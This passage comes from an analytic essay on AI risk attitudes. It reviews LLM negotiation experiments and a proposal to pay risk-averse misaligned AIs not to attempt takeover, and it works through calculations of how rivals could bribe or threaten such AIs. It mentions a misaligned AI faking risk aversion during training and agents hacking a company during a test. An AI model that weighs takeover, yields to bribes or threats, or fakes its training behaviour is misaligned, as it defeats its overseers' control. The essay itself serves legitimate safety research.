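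Some evidence suggests that models keep their style when they meet others with a different one. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models in a competitive game where they decide whether to enter a contest and how aggressively to play. Most models behaved much the same in a mixed group as they had against copies of themselves. Raising the risk made the Claude, Xiaomi and DeepSeek models more cautious throughout, while GPT-5.4 backed down selectively and Gemini hardly changed. The researchers inferred these risk profiles from play. All the models won about 17% of the time against copies of themselves, but identical players can expect equal win rates whatever their style, so this doesn't show that boldness is harmless or useless.

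*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and reports that they reason in sophisticated ways. This makes it harder to infer their attitudes to risk from their choices, because a model that escalates may be carrying out a plan based on what it expects its opponent to do.

### Caution or something else?

The negotiation results loosely fit the theory, since agents that hold out tend to get more than agents that concede. But differences in capability, opening offers or trained agreeableness could each produce the same pattern, even between agents with identical attitudes to risk.

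Capability clearly affects how well a model negotiates, but it doesn't explain everything. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, larger versions of the same Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. However, Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks but very different results in negotiation. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, a model's developer was a better predictor of which side would gain than its capability tier. Newer models still have trouble negotiating. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on deals with several terms, such as price, delivery and returns. The agents usually reached agreement but missed trades that would have helped both sides, and the best model scored only 42.3 out of 100.

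The opening offer strongly predicts the final price. In games between copies of the same model, Ríos and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much each side cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring. Who makes the first offer seems to matter less than what they ask for. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first proposal and 52.8% when the seller did.

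Anchoring may be one way that boldness helps an agent get more, as well as an alternative explanation for the gain. A bold agent might open with a high demand because it is less averse to a breakdown in talks, and the other agent might then stay close to that figure. To separate the effects of anchoring and boldness, an experimenter could write both agents' opening offers and see whether the bolder one still got more.

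Trained agreeableness is the most natural explanation for the trades at a loss and the sellers' unrewarded concessions, but it doesn't explain why Cosentino and colleagues' buyers, which ran on the same model as the sellers, held firm. Agreeableness can also vary with the situation. Pan and colleagues found that agents earned 13.7% more on average when they exchanged private messages with a simulated user during the talks than when they had only written instructions. They also tended to open with higher demands and make smaller concessions. There was no gain when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" or something similar. The same model can seem timid or bold depending on whether someone is guiding it, so its style in one negotiation is weak evidence of its attitude to risk.

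A tendency towards even splits could also hide the effect of caution. In one of Liang and Xu's conditions, an impatient buyer should in theory get about 13% of the surplus, but the language-model buyers got 40%, about three quarters of the way from the predicted share to an even split. If the same tendency applied to differences in risk attitude, the √x agent would get about $46 of $100 from a risk-neutral opponent instead of $33.

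For current leading models, the predicted effect is small even without that tendency. Claude Opus 5's answers about lotteries implied that its caution would cost it only $10 to $14 of a $200 surplus. Differences between models and roles are often larger than this, so researchers who don't control for them could easily miss the effect or mistake one of those differences for it. A better test would give copies of one model cautious and bold personas, check the personas with lotteries that include a chance of getting nothing, swap the roles and use large stakes.

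## Cautious AIs facing rival offers and threats

Today's leading models differ little in caution, but some researchers want developers to make AIs far more cautious. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed this in June 2026, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. They are worried about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers never intended. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has no other way to achieve much. If it were cautious enough about its own resources, its developer could pay it a modest wage not to try. Carl Shulman had already written about the idea in 2010, and he and Anna Salamon gave a talk on it in 2011.

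If a developer can win an AI's cooperation with a small offer, a hostile government or a bolder AI might be able to do the same, or frighten the AI into changing sides.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose a misaligned AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. It thinks an attempt to take over the world has a 50% chance of bringing it almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. The developer offers it $394 to cooperate, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will pay.

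The AI's utility cannot exceed 1, so the takeover attempt is worth less than 0.5 to it, however much there is to seize. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or about 0.5001, so the AI cooperates.

More generally, if a takeover would succeed with probability p and the AI expects to be paid with probability q, the developer has to offer at least

−100 × ln(1 − p/q) dollars

No sum is enough if p is as high as q. The table shows how much the developer must offer each of three kinds of AI when a takeover has a 50% chance of success.

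| AI's trust that it will be paid | CARA, α = 0.01 | √x | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $393 | 96% of everything | 98% of everything |
| 60% | $179 | 69% | 83% |
| 75% | $110 | 44% | 67% |
| 100% | $69 | 25% | 50% |

The √x agent is risk-averse too, but it would still demand at least a quarter of the universe. The proposal therefore needs an unusually cautious AI, one for which extra resources soon become almost worthless.

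If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly because the developer could misjudge the AI's caution, its trust or its confidence in a takeover. If the AI is much less risk-averse, with α = 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a developer could still afford for an AI capable enough to be dangerous. Too much caution causes a different problem, because an AI with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394.

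Payment could also get a misaligned AI to do useful work. Suppose the developer wants it to solve a safety problem, and solving it would cut the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while the CARA AI would do it for $1.99.

The payment scheme stops working once an AI is almost certain that it can take over. Thornley calculates that an AI with pay worth $800 today would attempt a takeover only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%, but a powerful enough AI might be that confident. Forethought hopes that earlier, weaker AIs will accept payment and help align the later ones.

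### When someone else makes an offer

A rival could try to hire a cautious AI away from its developer. In Forethought's example, the AI thinks the developer's $394 has a 51% chance of being paid and a rival's payment has at most a 50% chance. The AI then refuses any offer from the rival, however large. A risk-neutral AI with the same offer from its developer would leave for a 1% chance of about $20,100. Thornley says that once offers reach about $500, the cautious AI cares almost entirely about how credible they are.

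Forethought expects the developer to be a more credible payer than an outsider. An apparent outside offer could be the developer's own test, and a real outsider might not pay. The developer can commit publicly to paying and build a record of doing so.

The same reasoning works against the developer if the AI trusts the rival more. A rival that the AI thinks is 90% likely to pay can beat the developer's $394 with just $82. The developer can't win the AI back by raising its offer, so it has to become more trustworthy. If the AI thinks the developer is 51% likely to pay, even an unlimited salary is worth less than 0.51 to the AI, and a rival it thinks is 55% likely to pay can beat that with $263.

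A patient rival would also have some of the developer's advantages. Forethought argues that the developer can afford to pay the AI repeatedly until the AI trusts it, because the necessary sums are small. A rival can do the same, and someone who took over the developer's payment system might even inherit the developer's reputation.

The AI has reason to doubt the developer's claims about payments too, because the developer controls almost everything it sees. Developers and users are also likely to make fake offers, which reduce trust in real ones. Tests that imitate outside buyers make an AI less likely to trust real outside buyers, but an AI that has seen many fakes may start to doubt everyone. Forethought therefore suggests reserving certain channels for genuine offers. It also suggests honesty policies, a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and possibly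 a right for AIs to own property and sign contracts.

A bolder AI would be especially eager to buy a cautious AI's help. If it were risk-neutral, it would give up to 1% of the universe for help that raised its own chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The cautious AI might sell that help for less than $100. The bolder side would keep nearly all the gain, as when a CARA agent bargains over a large surplus, so mistrust may be all that prevents the deal.

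Bolder AIs could weaken the developer's offer even if they make no offer of their own. Suppose a cautious AI is 85% sure that the developer will keep its word but thinks there is a 40% chance that another AI will seize everything before the money can be used. The cautious AI then sees only a 51% chance of being paid and getting to use the money.

### Taking the bribe and keeping the salary

A disloyal AI keeps its salary unless the developer catches it. Suppose an AI is certain to be paid if it stays loyal, and a rival offers it an enormous sum for secret help, which it could keep even if caught. The table shows how much the AI would have to trust the rival before it accepted.

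| Chance of being caught | Trust needed if its pay is worth $100 | Trust needed if its pay is worth $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 99% |

A risk-neutral AI would accept a big enough bribe however little it trusted the offer. A cautious AI is much harder to tempt, but only if its salary already gives it most of what it wants. A salary of 10 cents a day would stop it from rebelling but could leave it open to bribery if the developer rarely catches disloyal AIs, so the developer has more reason to pay a higher salary when there are rivals.

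High pay, however, weakens the incentive from any later bonus. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether payment could produce honest work on problems where the developer can't check the answer. Thornley proposes a base payment for following instructions and a later bonus if humanity survives and approves of the work. But a $500 base payment already gives the AI 99.3% of its maximum utility. Even the largest bonus can add only the remaining 0.7%, so the AI would reject any plan with more than a 0.7% risk of losing its base pay. Thornley suggests paying the $500 almost regardless of what the AI proposes, or possibly lowering it. The AI would still prefer a base payment of $100 to a takeover attempt with a 63% chance of success. The lower payment would leave more room for a bonus, but also more room for a bribe, as the table shows.

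Another researcher, Alex Mallen, argued that risk-averse AIs would be easy to manipulate and that adversaries seemed to have the advantage. He had made a similar point about AIs that mainly want high scores. It takes so little to satisfy them that other people or AIs could steer them by offering their own incentives, perhaps without breaking into the developer's systems.

In reply, Thornley argued that the developer is more credible than an adversary and can better observe what the AI does. He added that an adversary could win over an AI that wasn't risk-averse with a big enough promise, even if the promise was barely believable. Thornley is right that caution protects an AI from strangers who make wild promises, but Mallen is right that an adversary with a good reputation can win over a cautious AI with a smaller offer. Mallen was more sympathetic to risk aversion as a backup in case an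 AI's goals turn out wrong, which is also how Thornley describes it.

### Threats

A threat can influence a cautious AI far more than a bribe. If the AI has $500, losing that money would lower its utility by 0.993 units, about 147 times the 0.007 units it would gain from unlimited wealth.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised this problem in the online discussion of the proposal. In his example, the AI gets a message, apparently from a foreign adversary, ordering it to help the adversary secretly take over the world. If the adversary judges that the AI isn't trying its hardest, it will bomb the AI's data centres and leave it with nothing. If the adversary wins, it will protect the AI and keep it supplied with resources for ever. Dai thought the AI would give in, because that seemed the best way to avoid disaster.

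Thornley replied that the developer can also threaten to leave the AI with nothing, by stopping its pay if it helps an adversary. The AI would have more reason to believe this threat, since the developer watches it closely and can easily stop paying it. An adversary sees less of what the AI does, so it may mistakenly spare an AI that refused or punish one that obeyed. Bombing a data centre is also harder than withholding pay, and a message that seems to come from an adversary may be one of the developer's tests.

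In the cases so far, the worst outcome for the AI is to end up with nothing. Dai also considered an AI that could end up worse off. Suppose it wants as many blue paperclips and as few red ones as possible, and each dollar buys one blue paperclip. An adversary can now threaten to make red ones. The AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, so its utility always stays below 1 but can fall without limit.

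The size of a threat therefore matters to a cautious AI, even though the size of an offer soon stops mattering. Such an AI is easier to scare with unlikely disasters than a bolder one, though harder to tempt with unlikely riches. To avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 red paperclips, this cautious AI would give up 116 blue ones, while a risk-neutral AI would give up a tenth of one. If the threat doubled to 2,000 red paperclips, the cautious AI would give up 1,079 blue ones and the risk-neutral AI a fifth of one.

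### Thornley's two ratios

The developer can still protect the AI by repairing the damage. Giving the AI 394 more blue paperclips multiplies e^(−0.01s) by e^(−3.94), or about 0.02, which removes 98% of the gap between the AI's utility and its upper limit, however many red paperclips there are. This is why Forethought says risk-averse AIs care almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing one.

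Thornley therefore treats the AI as trying to minimise the chance of a catastrophe that nobody repairs. Two things have to happen for that outcome: the adversary carries out its threat, and the repair fails. The AI gives in if the adversary's ratio is higher than the developer's, where

adversary's ratio = chance of attack if the AI refuses / chance of attack if it gives in

developer's ratio = chance that repair fails if the AI gives in / chance that repair fails if it refuses

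The adversary's ratio measures how much refusing raises the chance of an attack, and the developer's ratio measures how much giving in raises the chance that the damage goes unrepaired.

| | AI gives in | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adversary attacks | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that repair fails after an attack | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of unrepaired damage | 4.5% | 2% |

The adversary's ratio is 4 and the developer's is 9, so the AI refuses. The 5% in the first row allows for the adversary attacking by mistake. If the AI gives in, repair usually fails because the developer stops paying an AI it catches helping an adversary.

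Now suppose the developer is bad at spotting disloyalty and compensates AIs that gave in so often that repair fails for them only 30% of the time. The developer's ratio falls to 3, the chance of unrepaired damage after giving in falls to 1.5%, and the AI gives in. Each side therefore needs its response to depend closely on what the AI did. Thornley expects developers to win this contest because they can see more and have a longer record of keeping their commitments.

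### When the damage can't be repaired

Dai answered with a threat that would rule out repair. The adversary says that it will launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, for example by triggering a nuclear war, so that nobody can ever make more blue ones. Repair will probably fail whatever the AI does, which makes the developer's ratio about 1, so the adversary needs a ratio only slightly above 1. If the chance of an attack is 2 in 10,000 when the AI refuses and 1 in 10,000 when it gives in, the AI gives in, even though an attack is very unlikely either way.

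This objection is strongest for an AI that can end up much worse off than if it had nothing. If its utility can't fall below zero, an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster lowers its expected utility by at most 0.0001, and even a small risk of losing its salary would outweigh that. A developer assessing this danger therefore needs to know what the AI would consider worse than nothing, as well as how it chooses between prizes.

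Thornley replied that the developer could promise extra pay to any AI that produces credible evidence of a threat. The AI could then use the money before the adversary acted. A reward of $69 would halve the gap between the AI's utility and its maximum, which is enough to offset an adversary's ratio of 2. A reward of $461 would offset a ratio of 100. This remedy also depends on trust, because no reward can offset a ratio above 2 if the AI is only 50% sure of getting it.

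The AI also has to be able to use the reward for something that the later disaster can't undo. In a separate exchange with Byrnes, Thornley called this banking a payment. An AI that wants to create paperclips can bank its payment by making them. An AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could try launching them into space. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow for some banking. But an AI whose goals depend entirely on the Earth surviving would have little protection against a threat to destroy the Earth.

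Thornley also suggested that the developer could make its own threat, such as creating a small number of red paperclips if it catches the AI working for an adversary. The worst outcome for the AI would then be that both threats are carried out, and the developer is better placed than the adversary to see what the AI did. Alternatively, the developer could constantly test the AI with fake threats and, if the AI gave in to one, carry out a real punishment with a tiny probability. Given enough tests, yielding to any threat would look more dangerous to the AI than refusing.

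Dai had assumed that no developer would find it ethically acceptable to match the adversary's threat. Thornley wasn't sure whether developers would accept even his milder threats, and he thought developers might not need them. Milder threats would also create a new danger, because the developer would have to build a means of harming what the AI values, and a mistake or a thief could set it off.

Dai also argued that in an all-out war where the winner decides everything, resources are almost worthless to the AI until it has enough for a real chance of winning, and then become extremely valuable. The AI would therefore no longer behave like a CARA agent towards resources, just as even a cautious agent in the winner-take-all contract chose an erratic method if it was behind. Thornley accepted the logic but thought the situation unlikely. Even a fairly small chance that resources could soften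 the disaster would make the AI cautious again.

### The developer as a threat

Dai's last objection was that the developer is a permanent danger to the AI. It might stop paying the AI or take away what it has, because of human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. That danger adds up over the years, while an escape attempt risks detection only once, so the AI might eventually find it safer to escape. Dai compared the arrangement to making a scientist work for nominal pay by holding a treasured object hostage.

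Thornley answered that the AI would behave as if it were short-sighted. However rich it is, it badly wants about another $400 and cares little about getting more than that. If the developer pays $10 a day, earning the next $400 takes 40 days. A failed escape would put those payments at risk, and a disaster years from now hardly matters to the AI by comparison. Thornley compared the AI to a person who earns over $1 billion a year and will be fired if caught undermining their employer.

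This answer works if the AI's past earnings are safe. If the developer's mistake could also wipe out the AI's savings, the AI has much more to fear. With $1,000 saved, it would pay $116 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, for the same reason that it feared the red paperclips. More savings would make it more fearful. A developer could reduce the problem by letting the AI promptly spend its pay on things that nobody can take back, which would also leave adversaries with less to threaten.

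### Can developers train this kind of caution?

Forethought suggests several ways to make an AI risk-averse in resources. The simpler ones use familiar techniques. A developer could write risk aversion into the document that describes how its AI should behave, train the AI on texts that describe AIs as risk-averse, or train it to give risk-averse answers to hypothetical choices. The developer could also try activation steering, which adds a direction associated with risk aversion to the model's internal activity while it runs.

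A more ambitious method, Resource Lottery Training, uses real payments. The AI might choose between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. The developer rewards the choice that fits the desired level of caution, runs the lottery if the AI chose it, and lets the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

Another method would add payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Forethought calls this Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. It sets the pay so that an AI with the desired risk attitude gets the highest expected utility exactly when it gets the highest expected score on its training tasks. For α = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, one suitable rule is

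pay = −100 × ln(1 − 0.98 × score)

A score of 0.5 earns $67, and a score of 1 earns $391. The target AI values a sure score of 0.5 exactly as much as an even chance of 0 or 1, which gives the same score on average. A risk-neutral AI would prefer the gamble because it pays $196 on average, so pursuing money would sometimes lead it away from the best score.

All these methods need caution learned from small gambles to carry over to enormous ones, because developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tested whether caution carries over in this way. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the test choices, a safe option labelled "Cooperate" offered a smaller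 prize than the risky option but a better chance of winning it.

| Training method | How often the model chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| none | 2.45% |
| supervised fine-tuning (copying model answers) | about 65% |
| tie training | about 67% |
| direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | about 46% |

The researchers found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The training didn't significantly reduce scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The caution partly carried over from money to computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. The team also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of giving them. It preferred risk-averse reasoning to both risk-neutral and excessively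 cautious reasoning in every comparison, although recognising good answers is an easier task than producing them.

These results show that a model can stay cautious after a huge change in scale, but not reliably enough to prevent a takeover. Even with the best method, the model chose the risky option about a third of the time. If an AI had three independent opportunities and took each with that probability, it would take at least one about 70% of the time. The model was also given the probabilities in written problems, whereas an AI with a real opportunity would have to estimate its own chances. An overconfident AI might rebel despite being as cautious as its developer intended.

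Mallen also worried that a misaligned AI might fake risk aversion during training and drop it later. Thornley thinks an AI is less likely to fake risk aversion than more complicated goals, because developers may be able to instil a simple attitude to risk before the AI is capable of such deception. Forethought cites a study in which one pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose risk-averse options and describe itself as risk-averse. This supports the claim that risk aversion is quick to teach, but it doesn't show that it would last in an AI with a reason to fake it.

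Training could also produce the wrong kind of caution. Forethought notes that an AI rewarded for risk-averse choices might develop a broader trait, such as timidity or a lack of ambition. A timid AI might give in to threats that it would resist if it followed the CARA calculation, and a test that offers only lotteries wouldn't reveal this.

The Qwen study tested models alone, so it doesn't show how a trained model would respond when another agent tries to bribe or threaten it. Thornley has suggested a related experiment in response to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If the agents were after a high score, OpenAI could test whether offering them that score for not hacking would have stopped them. A direct test of the dispute between Dai and Thornley would have a second agent make offers and threats to the trained model, while varying how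 reliably both that agent and the developer keep their word.

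## Who chooses the risk attitude, and which attitudes survive

Forethought wants developers to make AIs cautious for safety, but a company that sends an AI agent to bargain may prefer a bold one. The developer, the company and the individual user can each shape the agent's attitude to risk through training, prompts or pay, and they don't all want the same thing. Competition can also determine which attitudes survive without anyone choosing them, if bold agents gain resources faster than cautious ones or lose them sooner.

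### Sending a bolder delegate

Suppose two companies are dividing $100, and each chooses either a √x agent or a risk-neutral one to bargain for it. The table shows what a company gets under the Nash solution.

| The company's agent | Against a √x agent | Against a neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| √x | $50 | $33 |
| neutral | $67 | $50 |

The neutral agent gets about $17 more whichever agent the other company sends. So both companies send one and are back at $50 each. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a delegate for its effect on the other side. A cautious company has the same reason to send a neutral agent as a neutral company does, because the theory predicts a sure deal and everyone prefers a sure $67 to a sure $50.

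A bargainer could try to get the same advantage by lying about its own attitude. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that under the Nash solution, if bargainers can claim any attitude except a risk-seeking one, each does best by claiming to be as close to risk-neutral as possible, so they divide a single good equally. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods, such as computing time and data. He found that any division two bargainers could reach by buying goods at market prices with equal budgets is also an equilibrium outcome when both can misreport.

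Without the ban on risk-seeking, if only sure divisions are possible, each side could always gain by sending a bolder agent. For example, an agent with utility x² gets $67 against a risk-neutral agent, and one with utility x³ gets $60 against the x² agent.

### What the other side has to see and believe

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why a delegate can get a better deal than the person who sends it. In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. If the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

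Schelling describes two ways to use a bargaining agent. The principal can give it instructions that are hard to change, or pick an agent with incentives of its own. An insurance company is an example of the second. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may be bluffing, but an insurer has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. A bold AI agent is like the insurer because its own ranking of gambles, rather than a fixed limit, leads it to hold out.

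If both companies use the same tactic and order their agents to insist on $67, the demands total $134 and there is no deal. Schelling warns of this stalemate, which could also happen if his buyer committed to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000. Two neutral agents would agree on $50 each.

A commitment that the other side can't see is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility". A company that secretly makes its agent bolder can hurt both itself and its rival, because the rival may offer too little and the talks may collapse. Announcing the change isn't enough, because every company would like its rival to believe that its agent is bold, even if it isn't.

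The rival must also believe that the company won't overrule its agent. Suppose the talks have a 10% chance of collapsing after each rejected offer, and the rival's √x agent makes the first offer. It has to offer $63.10 to satisfy a neutral agent with full authority. If it knows that the company itself has utility √x and would step in to save the deal, it has to offer only $44.75.

Schelling gives a similar warning. If a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling also observes that a negotiator may gain from being unable to receive messages. A company could imitate this by letting its agent sign deals and giving it no way to ask for new instructions, but the company would then have to accept the agent's mistakes. Segendorff's *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining* also treats authority as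 part of the problem. It compares two arrangements in which nations appoint agents to bargain over a public good and give them different amounts of authority.

### Two bold delegates in Chicken

When both companies send neutral agents, they lose nothing in bargaining but do lose in the dare-or-yield game over computing time. The next table uses that game's payoffs, on the assumption that the bolder agent dares when the two differ in boldness and that equally bold agents randomise.

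| The company's agent | Against √x | Against neutral | Against x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | $46 | $20 | $20 |
| neutral | $80 | $32 | $20 |
| x² | $80 | $80 | $9 |

If the companies can choose only between a neutral agent and a √x agent, each does better with the neutral one, whichever the other sends. When both send neutral agents, each company gets $32 instead of the $46 it would have earned if both had sent √x agents, because the chance of a collision rises from 9% to 36%.

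Adding the x² agent makes the choice of delegate itself a game of Chicken. Each company wants to be the only one with an x² agent. If both send one, the agents collide 82% of the time and the companies average $9. A company that has seen its rival's x² agent does better to send a more cautious one and take the $20, so the company that visibly commits first has the advantage.

### Matching the agent to its user

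Strategic delegation uses the agent's risk attitude to gain an advantage over others. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, instead ask which attitude would serve the user faithfully. They describe two friends, Nate and Kate, who agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would book the dull one. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't make the choice each of them would want.

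The report offers two models of such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude to produce good results. Human agents also fall into these two kinds. A personal assistant works out the terms with the client, whereas a lawyer must follow professional rules on how to act for a client.

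The case for a proxy is strongest when the user faces only chance, as Kate does. Making her assistant bolder wouldn't improve her odds of getting a table, so it would just expose her to a gamble she dislikes. If she were bargaining instead, a bolder agent might get her better terms, but she would have to weigh those against a higher risk of ending up with nothing. Suppose Kate has utility √x and that, against a √x opponent, a √x agent would get her $50 and a risk-neutral agent $67. She should send the neutral agent if it adds less than about 13 percentage points to the risk of failure. A risk-neutral user would accept up to 25 points.

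In theory the added risk is zero, but Dickinson's human bargainers failed to agree in 18% of the rounds where failure left both with nothing. A company that can absorb failed deals should therefore be more willing than Kate to use an agent bolder than itself.

Copying a user's attitude to risk also requires knowing it. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's hypothetical choices poorly predict what they do. They find that actual behaviour is more valid evidence, and that people's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their rankings of lotteries. Because such evidence is coarse, they suggest that assigning users to a few ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude in detail.

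They also argue for limits. A developer whose agents act recklessly risks legal claims and a damaged reputation, even if the agents were copying reckless users. The developer also has moral duties to users and to everyone else affected. There can be a "responsibility gap", in which an agent does harm that neither user nor developer intended and nobody seems answerable for it. Chicken adds a further reason for limits, because when a user chooses an x² agent, the other side bears part of the harm from every collision.

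### Paying a cautious agent to act neutrally

A company may have to use an agent whose developer has made it cautious for safety reasons. As with hedge-fund traders, the right pay can give the agent a different attitude towards the company's money, and Forethought argues that it can be any attitude the company wants. If the agent's utility for its pay is u, and the company wants it to treat the company's gains as if it had utility v, the pay should satisfy

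u(pay) = k × v(company's gain)

for some positive number k. The same rule could make the agent as cautious as Kate or as neutral as a large firm.

The CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets only $921 of a $1 million surplus when it bargains for itself against a neutral opponent. The company could instead pay the agent by the rule that Forethought proposes for training, replacing the training score with the agent's share of the surplus. The agent's utility then rises in proportion to the company's gain, so it bargains like a neutral agent. It gets $500,000 for the company and earns $67 itself.

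A very small commission works almost as well. If the agent earns one dollar for every million it wins, its total pay is so small compared with 1/α that it is nearly risk-neutral, and it wins about $499,400. At a 1% commission it would win only about $45,700, because the pay is then large enough to make it cautious again. But if the √x agent starts with nothing, a flat commission of any size leaves it with a third of the surplus, so it needs pay that rises with the square of the gain, as in the purchasing case.

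Like a low salary, these schemes leave the agent open to bribes. They also work only on agents that want money. Prompting or further training would change a current language model's attitude to risk more directly.

Simple bonuses can also go wrong by making an agent's attitude to risk irrelevant. Forethought points out that this happens when pay can take only two values, as in a winner-take-all contest. If the purchasing agent described at the start gets a fixed bonus for any deal, it takes the sure $40. If it gets the bonus only for saving at least $50, it demands $100. The company's bonus rule decides whether the agent gambles, perhaps without the company noticing.

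### Bets that compound

Companies may also copy whichever agents earned more. In bargaining, neutral agents would then replace √x agents at no cost to the companies as a group. In Chicken, if agents recognise who is bolder, the population settles at about 81% x² agents and 19% neutral ones. Agents in this mix earn $22 on average, less than half of what agents in an all-√x population would earn.

Both results depend on average earnings. When an agent stakes what it has already won, the average can be misleading. Suppose a bet is equally likely to double the stake or lose 60% of it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a risk-neutral agent stakes everything in every round. One win and one loss then leave it with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its starting wealth.

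An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth multiplies it over one win and one loss by

(1 + f) × (1 − 0.6f)

This is largest at f = ⅓, where it equals 1.067. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the general rule that wealth grows fastest in the long run when the stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The table shows the results for agents that start with $1 and bet 20 times.

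| Stake each round | Utility function that leads to it | Mean after 20 rounds | Median after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| about one sixth | −1/x | $1.93 | $1.63 |
| one third (Kelly) | log x | $3.64 | $1.91 |
| two thirds | √x | $12.22 | $1.00 |
| everything | x | $38.34 | $0.11 |

If a Kelly bettor and a risk-neutral one bet on the same coin tosses, the risk-neutral one is ahead only 13% of the time after 20 rounds and 0.3% after 100. Even the √x agent bets too much for its typical wealth to grow. Staking half the Kelly amount slows growth much less than staking double, so an agent that is unsure of the odds has a reason to err towards caution.

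An agent can also lose ground by being too cautious. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would stake about $32 on this bet whether it had $100 or $1 million. It gains $6.40 per round on average, while the Kelly bettor's gains grow with its wealth, so the CARA agent's share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. Forethought counts this as a safety advantage, because a misaligned AI that is so reluctant to invest can hardly grow rich enough to take control gradually. But the same reluctance would make CARA agents fall behind any bolder AIs that invested well.

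The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's rule as the right one for everybody. A risk-neutral agent wants the highest mean, and staking everything gives it a mean of $38 instead of $3.64, so the choice isn't a mistake even though the agent will almost certainly fall behind. Kelly's result describes which bettors will probably end up with the most, but an agent may care about something else.

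### Why the richest bettor is probably a bold one

The neutral bettor's mean is so high because a few neutral bettors become extremely rich. Suppose 100 Kelly bettors and 100 neutral ones each start with $1 and make 20 bets, with separate coin tosses for each bettor. About three quarters of the Kelly bettors finish with more than $1, and about three quarters of the neutral ones finish with less. Yet the richest of the 200 is a neutral bettor about 98% of the time.

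A neutral bettor that wins 15 of its 20 bets has $336, more than the $315 a Kelly bettor has after winning all 20. Any single neutral bettor has a 2% chance of winning 15 or more, but among 100 of them, at least one probably will. An observer who looks only at the most successful agents would conclude that bold betting is more profitable, although the typical bold agent lost almost nine tenths of its money.

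### Selection in markets

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a market in which traders' bets set the prices. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, one who has correct beliefs and follows Kelly's rule eventually drives out those who keep investing differently. So a trader can act rationally on correct beliefs and still be driven out because of its attitude to risk.

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that mistaken traders could come to dominate a market. Their "noise traders" underestimate an asset's risk, so they hold more of it and earn higher average returns than equally risk-averse traders with correct beliefs. The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. In the betting example, an agent with utility −1/x should stake about a sixth of its wealth. If it underestimates the risk and stakes a third, it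 bets at the Kelly rate, and its wealth grows faster than that of an agent with the same utility and correct beliefs. If it underestimated the risk by much more, it would bet above the Kelly rate and its wealth would grow more slowly.

That model assumes the noise traders are too small a group to affect prices, which is hard to maintain once they own most of the market. In 2006 Blume and Easley returned to the question with traders who choose how much to save and can trade claims on every possible event. They found that if total resources stay within bounds, a trader's survival depends on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs, not on its attitude to risk. Cautious traders can survive because they can adjust their saving as well as their bets. When traders can't insure against every event, accurate beliefs no longer guarantee survival. AI agents that must reinvest a fixed share of what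 they earn look more like the traders in the 1992 model.

### Winner-take-all selection

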